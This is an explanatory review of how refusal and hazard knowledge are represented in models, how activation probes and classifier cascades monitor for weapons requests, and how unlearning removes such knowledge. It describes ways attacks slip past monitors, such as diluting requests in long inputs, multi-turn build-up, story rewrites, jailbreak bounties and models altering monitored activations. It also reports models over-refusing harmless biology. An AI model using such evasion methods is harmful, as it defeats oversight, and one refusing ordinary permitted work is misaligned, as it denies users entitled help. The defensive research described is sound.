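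*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) also found that refusal develops late. In OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from throughout training, the final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction for the same contrast before further training. Removing the final direction eliminated refusals but hardly affected the model's moral judgments. Refusal in OLMo-3 seemed to depend on a narrow signal of harm, whereas in Llama it drew on broader moral content. These differences between models are tentative because the main causal test covered only 42 pairs of requests, all in OLMo-3.

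Refusal also seems to have several representations. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of incomplete requests. The directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other, and differences in topic didn't explain this. But steering strongly along any of them made the model refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected the reason it gave.

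The weights show a similar division. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that mattered most for producing harmful answers, refusing requests, explaining harm and detecting it. The four sets were largely separate. Setting about 0.0005–0.001% of a model's weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers but left the model able to recognize and explain harm. The five test categories included malware and hate speech but not biological weapons, so the result may not carry over to a subject where harmful answers require specialized knowledge.

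### Biology or danger?

DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, asked whether a model's refusal features respond to dangerous biology or to biology in general. In a weekend project, DeLeeuw gave Gemma 2 2B three groups of 100 prompts: harmless biology, biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, and subjects closer to real hazards. For 82 prompts in the first group, 76 in the second and 33 in the third, the model complied while features associated with refusal were active.

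The model complied with only 84, 76 and 33 prompts in the three groups, so the features were active on nearly every prompt it answered. The drop from 82 to 33 therefore doesn't show that they respond more often to harmless biology. DeLeeuw suggests that the features may detect biology, but without prompts on other subjects, we can't tell whether they would be active on almost anything. DeLeeuw selected the features statistically, and many turned out to respond to general technical or policy vocabulary.

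The models' answers are more direct evidence that a model can confuse topic with danger. On a smaller set of prompts, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% of the harmless biology questions and 95% of those closest to real hazards. Llama 3.2 1B distinguished the two groups better, refusing 30% and 91%. These are very small models, and larger ones may do much better.

### Hazard features in protein models

Features in a model that designs proteins can't be responding to talk about danger, as a language model's features can, because the model works with molecules. In a 48-hour hackathon project, researchers trained SAEs on RFDiffusion3, which designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, which predicts their shapes. They then trained probes to separate proteins linked to virulence, the capacity to cause disease, from harmless ones.

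The best probe on SAE features had an area under the curve of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for raw activations from the same layer. The test set had only 55 proteins and the uncertainty on the best score was about 0.10, so this difference could easily be due to chance. In most layers, SAE features did worse than raw activations. A specialized classifier had previously reached 0.92 on a different test set. Some individual features scored up to about 0.8, but working out what they represent would take a lot of expert labor.

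The score of 0.82 came from a test in which no protein in the test set was related to any in the training set. Without that separation, the score rose to 0.88. With it, the performance of a probe on an early layer of RFDiffusion3 fell almost to chance, so that probe had mostly learned to recognize protein families. Family resemblance can skew a virulence detector's results much as academic formatting skewed those of the prompt classifier.

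## Can reading a model's activations catch dangerous requests while it is in use?

A probe can monitor live conversations as well as classify stored prompts, because the model already computes the activations the probe needs. In the 2024 study of prompts about biological weapons, Anthropic's researchers were still testing the idea on small datasets. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all using probes on publicly available models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models run with "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

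### From token scores to an alarm

A monitoring probe gives every token a score as the model reads a request and writes its answer. In a linear probe, the score is the quantity *w* · *h* + *b* from logistic regression, which is above zero when the estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

One token's score is unreliable, because an alarming word can raise it in a harmless text. The monitor therefore smooths the scores, for example with a moving average:

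new average = 0.25 × latest score + 0.75 × old average

Suppose the average is −3 during a harmless answer about vaccines, and the word "anthrax" then scores 5. The average rises only to −1 and falls again as harmless words follow. If the answer instead turns dangerous and every token scores 3, the average rises from −3 to −1.5, then −0.4, then 0.5, passing a threshold of zero at the third token. The monitor needs to store only the current average between tokens.

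When the average passes the threshold, the monitor can stop the answer or send the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier. The second arrangement is called a cascade. Its first stage can have a low threshold, because a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't block the answer.

Training a probe for this job is harder than training one to classify whole texts, because the labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges might begin with the same harmless question about bacteria before one turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning.

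To avoid this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave more weight in training to the positions with the highest scores:

weight at position *t* = exp(*z*(*t*)) / (sum of exp(*z*) over all positions)

Here *z*(*t*) is the average score over the latest 16 tokens. If an exchange had only three positions, with scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third would get 99.8% of the weight. Training would then hardly penalize the probe for scoring the start of a dangerous exchange as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule gives the most suspicious-looking passage most of the weight, so training concentrates on preventing false alarms. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got past the probe, and using both worked best.

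### The cost of monitoring

Suppose a model has 46 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. A probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per entry in each layer, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). Cunningham and colleagues compare this with running a separate, small language model with four billion weights over the same text. The small model takes about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

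The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is fair because the model can't answer without them. But a probe usually has to be retrained for each new model, whereas one text classifier can screen requests for several. Also, only someone with access to the model's activations can use a probe.

### Anthropic's monitor for weapons content

Anthropic's 2025 system used one text classifier for requests and another for answers. It added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. It could also miss harm that was apparent only when the request and answer were read together, as when the answer used code words.

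Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the whole exchange, which was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. Next, they put a smaller text classifier in front of it, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

The finished system, published in January 2026, looks for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

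final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. They compare it with the three earlier designs, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system:

| System | Relative cost | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers |
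|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Smaller text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The researchers' headline figure of a 40-fold saving compares the last system with the second. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which had already helped make the third system cheaper. The change from the third system to the last cut costs about eightfold, and we can see where that came from. The smaller text classifier had accounted for about 77% of the third system's cost. Replacing it with a nearly free probe leaves 23%, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces that by almost half:

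27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is a smaller improvement than it seems, because the rebuilt version of the 2025 system had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems, which had no probe, refused slightly less than the final one. The probe's clear benefit was that it needed little computation.

To test the final system, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Testers spent over 1,700 hours looking for one. The researchers counted a strategy as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found one such strategy, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight questions.

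This was the lowest rate of the four systems, but a single discovery is too little to show that the last system is the most robust, because even at the third system's rate we would expect only one or two discoveries in 198,000 attempts. Experts outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A reward program can therefore miss attacks that more determined people would find.

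### Long inputs and other surprises

A probe can do well in testing and then fail in use because real inputs differ from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts because activations from very long ones take up too much memory. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a harmful request next to several large software projects. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of such attacks.

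For example, suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the 900,000 tokens of code around it each score −1. The average over the whole input is −0.999, very close to the −1 it would be without the request.

Using the highest token score instead of the average can cause false alarms, because a longer input has more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. One design based on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

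The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within every run of ten neighboring tokens, then takes the highest of these averages:

average ending at token *t* = (sum of *α*(*j*) × *v*(*j*)) / (sum of *α*(*j*)), for the ten tokens *j* up to *t*

Here *v*(*j*) is a token's score and *α*(*j*) is a weight, also computed from the activations, that sets how much the token counts. A short harmful passage can raise an alarm however long the rest of the input is, but a single odd token usually can't. This probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs, although its training data contained no long inputs. Training a different probe directly on long inputs gave slightly better results but cost 22 times as much.

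The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design performed about as well overall as the researchers' own, and it also relied on the highest-scoring tokens.

Length was only one of the differences they tested. The table compares the simple averaging probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they asked to classify the text:

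| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
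| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did much better than the averaging probe on long inputs and known jailbreaks, but only slightly better on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Real attackers can keep changing their requests until one gets through. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and that preventing them may be extremely hard or even impossible.

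Google combined the probe and the language model, Flash, in a cascade. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. The researchers measured performance with a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. When the probe passed on about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report a cascade that did better than Flash and cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

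Many of the error bars overlap, so these comparisons are less certain than they look. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Flash has a lower overall error than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models. The evidence for cascades is stronger than the evidence that a probe can replace a language model.

### What activations add to the text

Since a probe can use only what is in the conversation, a good enough text classifier could in principle do everything a probe does. In practice, a probe can catch some of what text classifiers miss.

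Cunningham and colleagues tested an activation probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons. When each detector was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of these attempts. It did almost as well as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one built from a model a third of that size. The probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone, and also better than the two text classifiers together, which would cost more to run.

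This seems to be because the probe and the text classifier made different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same exchanges they tested on, which would normally inflate the result, but weighting the probe and the text classifier equally worked nearly as well.

An invented example shows how the combination can help. Suppose that an immunologist asks about a toxin and gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the text classifier. With Anthropic's weights, the final score is

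0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−4) = −0.7

so with a threshold of zero the answer goes ahead. A dangerous request in disguise might get 4 from the probe and −1 from the text classifier, for a final score of 1.75, and the system would block it. Either detector alone would have got one of these cases wrong.

A probe might recognize a disguised request that a text classifier misses, because the model has to work out what the request means in order to answer it, and its activations may reflect that meaning. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models fine-tuned to converse in ciphers. Although the probes were trained on the original models, before this fine-tuning, they scored harmful exchanges higher than harmless ones in almost 99% of comparisons.

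Rozenfeld and colleagues compared their monitor, GAVEL, with GPT-4 as a judge of the text. The two did about equally well on plain conversations. When the researchers mixed harmless chat into the harmful conversations, GPT-4 detected only 12% of those that encouraged delusions and 15% of those involving election interference, while GAVEL detected more than 85% in every category. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might do much better.

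In Anthropic's comparison, the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifier was built from Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the benefit of combining them may have come from using two different models. A larger text classifier might catch more, but Kramár and colleagues note that running one as capable as the monitored model on every exchange could double the total cost.

A text classifier is also useful because activations aren't always a reliable guide. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found that some models, when instructed to, can alter the activations a monitor reads. In a cascade, however, the text classifier receives only the exchanges the probe flags, so it can't correct the mistake if the probe gives a dangerous request a low score. A company can check for such mistakes by also sending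 the classifier a random sample of unflagged exchanges.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose that a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
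- Share of alarms that are real: 90 / 5,090 ≈ 1.8%

Catching all 100 dangerous exchanges would raise this share only to about 2%. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.0009%, or one harmless exchange in 111,000. We don't know how many of the exchanges that Anthropic's system flags are dangerous, because the 0.05% includes both true and false alarms.

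How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only withholds an answer, 5,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges may be acceptable. It would not be acceptable to close accounts or report users to the police, because 98 of every 100 alarms would involve harmless users.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, 81 true and 50 false alarms remain, so about 62% are real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both respond to the names of pathogens, harmless requests that name one will tend to set off both.

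Another approach is to search for unsafe patterns across many conversations, as OpenAI does with automated systems. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company worries less about a single answer getting past one safeguard, because someone trying to build a weapon would probably need repeated help with specific problems. Each request gives the monitor another chance to detect misuse, but the chances aren't independent, since a disguise that works once may work again. Repeated alarms also don't prove bad intent, because a virologist might set off the same false alarm every day.

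### Biologists who set off the alarm

False alarms are likely to be concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects. Suppose that 10,000 of the company's 10 million exchanges are about legitimate research on pathogens, and that half of the 5,000 false alarms come from these exchanges. The detector would then flag 25% of them, even though its overall false positive rate is 0.05%.

These numbers are invented, but published tests show the same tendency. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, about ten times its rate for harmless coding prompts. Replacing the probe with a language model wouldn't necessarily help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of the same questions.

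He and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way probes combine token scores. The false alarms persisted even though Anthropic's training data contained many harmless technical conversations. If training gives most weight to the highest scores, as in Anthropic's method, a few technical terms can determine the result. Suppose a question about making vaccines has one passage full of pathogen names that scores 6, while its other passages score −3. Every passage of a dangerous request scores 2. The vaccine question looks more dangerous if we compare only the highest scores. If we average the three highest scores instead, the vaccine question gets 0 and the dangerous request gets 2.

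The researchers therefore trained probes on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows, each 16 tokens long. They also penalized uneven scores in harmless exchanges, to discourage isolated peaks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless exchanges, these probes detected about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes did. Reading the outputs of attention or MLP blocks also worked better than reading the residual stream.

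The requirement for several windows is weaker than it sounds because a new window starts at every token. Neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight could contain the same alarming word. A false positive rate of 1% would also be far too high for a monitor that acts alone, because it would produce about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges, but it could be acceptable for the first stage of a cascade. The result mainly shows that a better training method can reduce a probe's dependence on vocabulary.

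Rozenfeld and colleagues tried to make alarms more specific with GAVEL, which detects 23 simple elements, such as making a threat or discussing tax, and raises an alarm only when they occur in combinations set by written rules. Its phishing rule, for example, requires the model to be creating content that tells someone to click a link, asks them to provide something, or involves personal information. A similar rule for biology might require a dangerous pathogen, laboratory instructions and a plan to harm people, so that a pathogen's name alone wouldn't trigger it. That rule could miss an attacker who asks for the instructions without mentioning the plan.

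Rules also make mistakes easier to investigate, because a reviewer can see which elements caused an alarm and where they appeared. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time a small model took to produce each token. But the researchers tested it on nine kinds of misuse, none of them biological. The false positive rate was close to zero on harmless conversations they had generated to resemble the misuse, but 8.8% on a public collection of ordinary chats, a rate that would mean 880,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless exchanges.

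Companies can also change what happens to the people they flag. When OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards block someone, the company lets them easily retry the request on a less capable model. It also reserves its most sensitive cybersecurity and biological capabilities for "trusted defenders". A similar arrangement for biologists could let an established laboratory continue its work, though a student or an independent researcher might find it harder to prove they can be trusted.

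Even a perfect monitor wouldn't prevent all wrongful refusals, because the model itself can refuse requests. In OpenAI's tests without a monitor, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 1.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology prompts, up from 94.3% for Sol.

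## Can dangerous knowledge be removed once it has been located?

A monitor protects only the copies of a model that its developer runs. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the monitor and train it further. Removing the knowledge itself could make those copies safer too, and would leave less for a jailbreak to extract. But "removal" can mean quite different things:

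- Suppression changes the model's activations during a run and leaves its weights alone.
- Unlearning edits the weights of a finished model so that it no longer has the knowledge.
- Training-time methods keep the model from learning the material, or confine it to weights that the developer can delete.

### How researchers score removal

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual test, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers. The current version has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). The experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or a step toward it, to avoid publishing a guide to weapons. If removal works, accuracy on the biology questions (WMDP-Bio) should fall to about 25%, the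 score expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects, should stay the same.

Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models were about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

The scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore also used a stricter set of 868 questions, which excludes those that three other models could answer from the answer options alone.

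Multiple-choice questions also test facts one at a time, so a model with a high score may be unable to combine them into a working plan. A model with a low score may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it.

### Scrambling the activations

The best-known unlearning method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains a few layers of the model to reduce this loss:

loss = |*h*(hazardous) − *cu*|² + α|*h*(general) − *h*₀(general)|²

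Here *h* is an activation in the model being edited, *h*₀ is the same activation in the original model, and *u* is a fixed random direction, multiplied by a number *c*. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless vector. The second, weighted by α, keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Researchers can do this with examples of both kinds of text, without knowing where the model stores the hazardous knowledge.

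Li and colleagues first published a version that pushed activations from "expert" toward "novice" instead of in a random direction. In Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, it lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3%. That removed 89% of the model's advantage over guessing:

(65.5 − 29.3) / (65.5 − 25) = 0.89

Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and college biology hardly changed (65.3% to 64.6%), but virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. The model had lost introductory knowledge of virology along with the hazardous material.

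### Suppressing features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a more direct approach, because researchers can look up features related to dangerous biology and turn them down. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. To exclude answers that were right by chance, they tested suppression only on questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answers. Gemma 2B got 44% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, but only 172 questions (13.5%) passed this check.

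One feature responded to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with over 99% confidence. Setting the feature to zero had no effect, but when the researchers set it to about −20, far outside its natural range, the model chose a wrong answer with over 99% confidence.

A model that didn't know the answer would spread its guesses and be right in about 6 of the 24 orders, so the edit seems to have replaced one belief with another rather than made the model ignorant. The feature is also about natural selection, which is part of any school biology course, so editing it may damage harmless knowledge.

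Suppressing ten or more features in Gemma 2 2B lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy about as much as RMU did, but it harmed answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more. It raised the model's prediction error on ordinary web text less than RMU did. The researchers also kept the same triggers but pushed the activations in random directions. This was much less effective in Gemma 2 2B, so the features' directions mattered there. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well, which suggests that suppression was mostly disrupting the model whenever biology came up.

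Later results for suppression look better, at least on cybersecurity. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting Zephyr-7B's activations lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point. But suppression is useful only when the developer controls how the model runs.

### Why the knowledge comes back

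Unlearning changes the weights, but it can leave knowledge in them that probes can't detect. Li and colleagues trained probes on every layer of their edited models, and the probes could identify the correct answers only slightly more often than chance. But when the researchers trained an edited model further on cybersecurity text, its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions recovered.

Further training can restore the knowledge even when the training material is unrelated to it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which lowered its WMDP-Bio accuracy from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material, and accuracy rose to 78.3%. The new text could hardly have taught the model that much about pathogens, so most of the knowledge must still have been there.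 O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also restored knowledge after circuit breaking, another method that scrambles activations.

We would expect this if the edit overrides the knowledge without erasing it, as edits of single facts may do. Farrell and colleagues discuss evidence that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous text and adding a large vector that drowns out everything else. Newer methods resist relearning somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares its own method with another that starts from nearly the same accuracy, and finds that its own lets less of the knowledge return.

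### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't recover knowledge it never learned, so one approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch. They had a language model list key terms from papers on hazardous biology, and their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a classifier to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

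The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think finding good text to train on may be harder. Their models were also fairly weak, since even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio.

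Even more careful filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

Dropping whole documents is also wasteful, because a long and useful article can be lost over one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model performed only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the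 figure was only about 1/30. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, though even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

Interpretability helped here with filtering the training data, not with locating medical knowledge in the new model. Rathi and Radford took about 600 medical features from an SAE for another model, Gemma 2 9B, and used them to label medical tokens in a sample of text. They then used those labels to train a classifier that took much less compute to run, and filtered the training data with it.

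### Choosing the location in advance

Filtering doesn't require knowing where a model would have stored a concept. Gradient routing instead sets the location before training begins. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, which determines how much every weight should change to reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked some of these changes so that the model learned from chosen text mainly in one small region, which they could then delete.

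In a model with 0.7 billion weights, researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the model's error more on general text than on hazardous text. They then trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and on two hazardous examples to see whether the knowledge returned. Its error remained 0.182 higher than before the deletion on hazardous text and 0.032 higher on general text. The increase on hazardous text was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement, so the neurons had stored more than those words.

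Once a region starts to specialize in a subject, the model tends to use and update that region when it trains on related text, even if nobody has labeled the text. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. It is the method's main advantage over filtering, where the model still learns from every dangerous document the filter misses.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured absorption with a refined method called selective gradient masking. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, confined the Spanish to designated weights and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they deleted those weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens it had seen.

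They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. This removed more biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects, but required the equivalent of 5–6% more compute. The model took 350 training steps to relearn biology, as many as after strict filtering, compared with 50 after RMU. It was too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, so the experiment shows that the method works on a broad subject but not that it removes a dangerous ability.

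Both methods require training a new model. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their experts. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that hazardous text used most relative to general text. Further training moved hazardous knowledge into the copies while the original experts practiced working without them. The researchers then deleted the copies and used a light version of RMU to clean up what was left. They call the method REX. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in percent:

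| Model | Original | RMU | RMU, then fine-tuning | REX | REX with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

Putting the deleted experts back into Qwen raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which is good evidence that they held the knowledge. The fine-tuning comparison is less even than it looks, because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX models with the hazardous experts still in place, where they could absorb relevant changes, and deleted them afterwards. That order suits a developer preparing a model for release. Someone who downloads the public version and trains it wouldn't have those experts, so the last column doesn't measure how well the released model would resist that training.

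Intern-S2 also shows how much the removal can depend on the cleanup. Deleting the experts lowered its score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the cleanup with RMU caused the rest of the drop. The score may have later risen to 55.0% because the effect of RMU was wearing off.

### The overlap with medicine

All these methods require someone to decide which knowledge is dangerous, but in biology the same facts can often be used to help or harm. A vaccine developer needs to know how a virus enters cells and which mutations help it escape the immune system, and this knowledge could also help someone make the virus more harmful. WMDP has many questions on viral vectors, which doctors use in gene therapy. Cloud and colleagues point out that removing only text about weapons may leave a model able to work out the missing information from general biology, while removing enough to prevent that could make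 the model useless to biologists.

The side effects fall mostly on harmless knowledge that overlaps with the dangerous kind. With REX, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the accuracy lost on MMLU, though they made up only 15% of its questions. Rathi and Radford's models lost medical knowledge and a little biology, but no other science. Shilov and colleagues note that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch nearly all hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

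The same fact can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes, so locating a concept more precisely wouldn't solve this problem. Some subjects are easier to separate than others. Li and colleagues argue that a model could lose the history of weapons programs without becoming much worse at developing countermeasures. They didn't try to remove knowledge of chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage.

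Developers could instead keep two versions, as Jin and colleagues propose, and give the full one only to approved researchers. A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users and withhold the database from everyone else. A vaccine laboratory could then get the help it needs from a model that hasn't learned the material.

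## How far is present understanding from what is wanted?

A company that has removed dangerous knowledge from a model would like to be able to say that none is left. A company about to release a model would like to say that it has no harmful plans. Both statements claim that something is absent, and present tools are much better at showing that something is there. The table gives four claims in order of difficulty:

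| Claim | Tools that can support it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model is representing biological weapons now | Probes, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | Error rates for text unlike the test data |
| That representation caused this answer | Steering, ablation, patching, attribution graphs | Explanations of attention and of long chains of reasoning |
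| These are all the model's concepts related to biological weapons | SAEs and catalogs of neurons, which give partial lists | A way to measure what the lists leave out |
| The model has no dangerous concept or plan that researchers missed | None | A complete account of the model, and a way to tell a plan from harmless knowledge |

Researchers can experiment on particular texts to check whether a concept is active or whether it caused an answer. But a claim about all of a model's concepts also covers texts nobody has tried.

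### Explaining more than one word

Most methods for tracing causes explain a single run of the network, which produces one token. Current models often write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. Google DeepMind's interpretability team pointed out in 2025 that this makes causes much harder to trace. The model chooses each token partly at random, so changing one early sentence can lead to a completely different chain of thought.

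Researchers can still find out which sentences mattered by having the model continue many times from different points. Suppose a model solves a maths problem in 30 of 100 continuations that start just before a certain sentence, and in 80 of 100 that start just after it. The sentence raised the chance of a right answer by about 50 percentage points. This method identifies sentences worth studying, but it doesn't explain what the model computed as it wrote them. One team described a reasoning problem for which it had no satisfying way to reverse-engineer the computation.

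### Measuring what a list leaves out

One step toward a complete list is to measure how often a known feature fails to activate on text about its concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a way to do this for concepts that a simple program can't recognize. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 short pieces of text and rated each from 0 to 10 for relevance to a concept. Researchers could then count how many of the relevant pieces activated the feature. They found that the features didn't fit their labels perfectly, and saw some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic.

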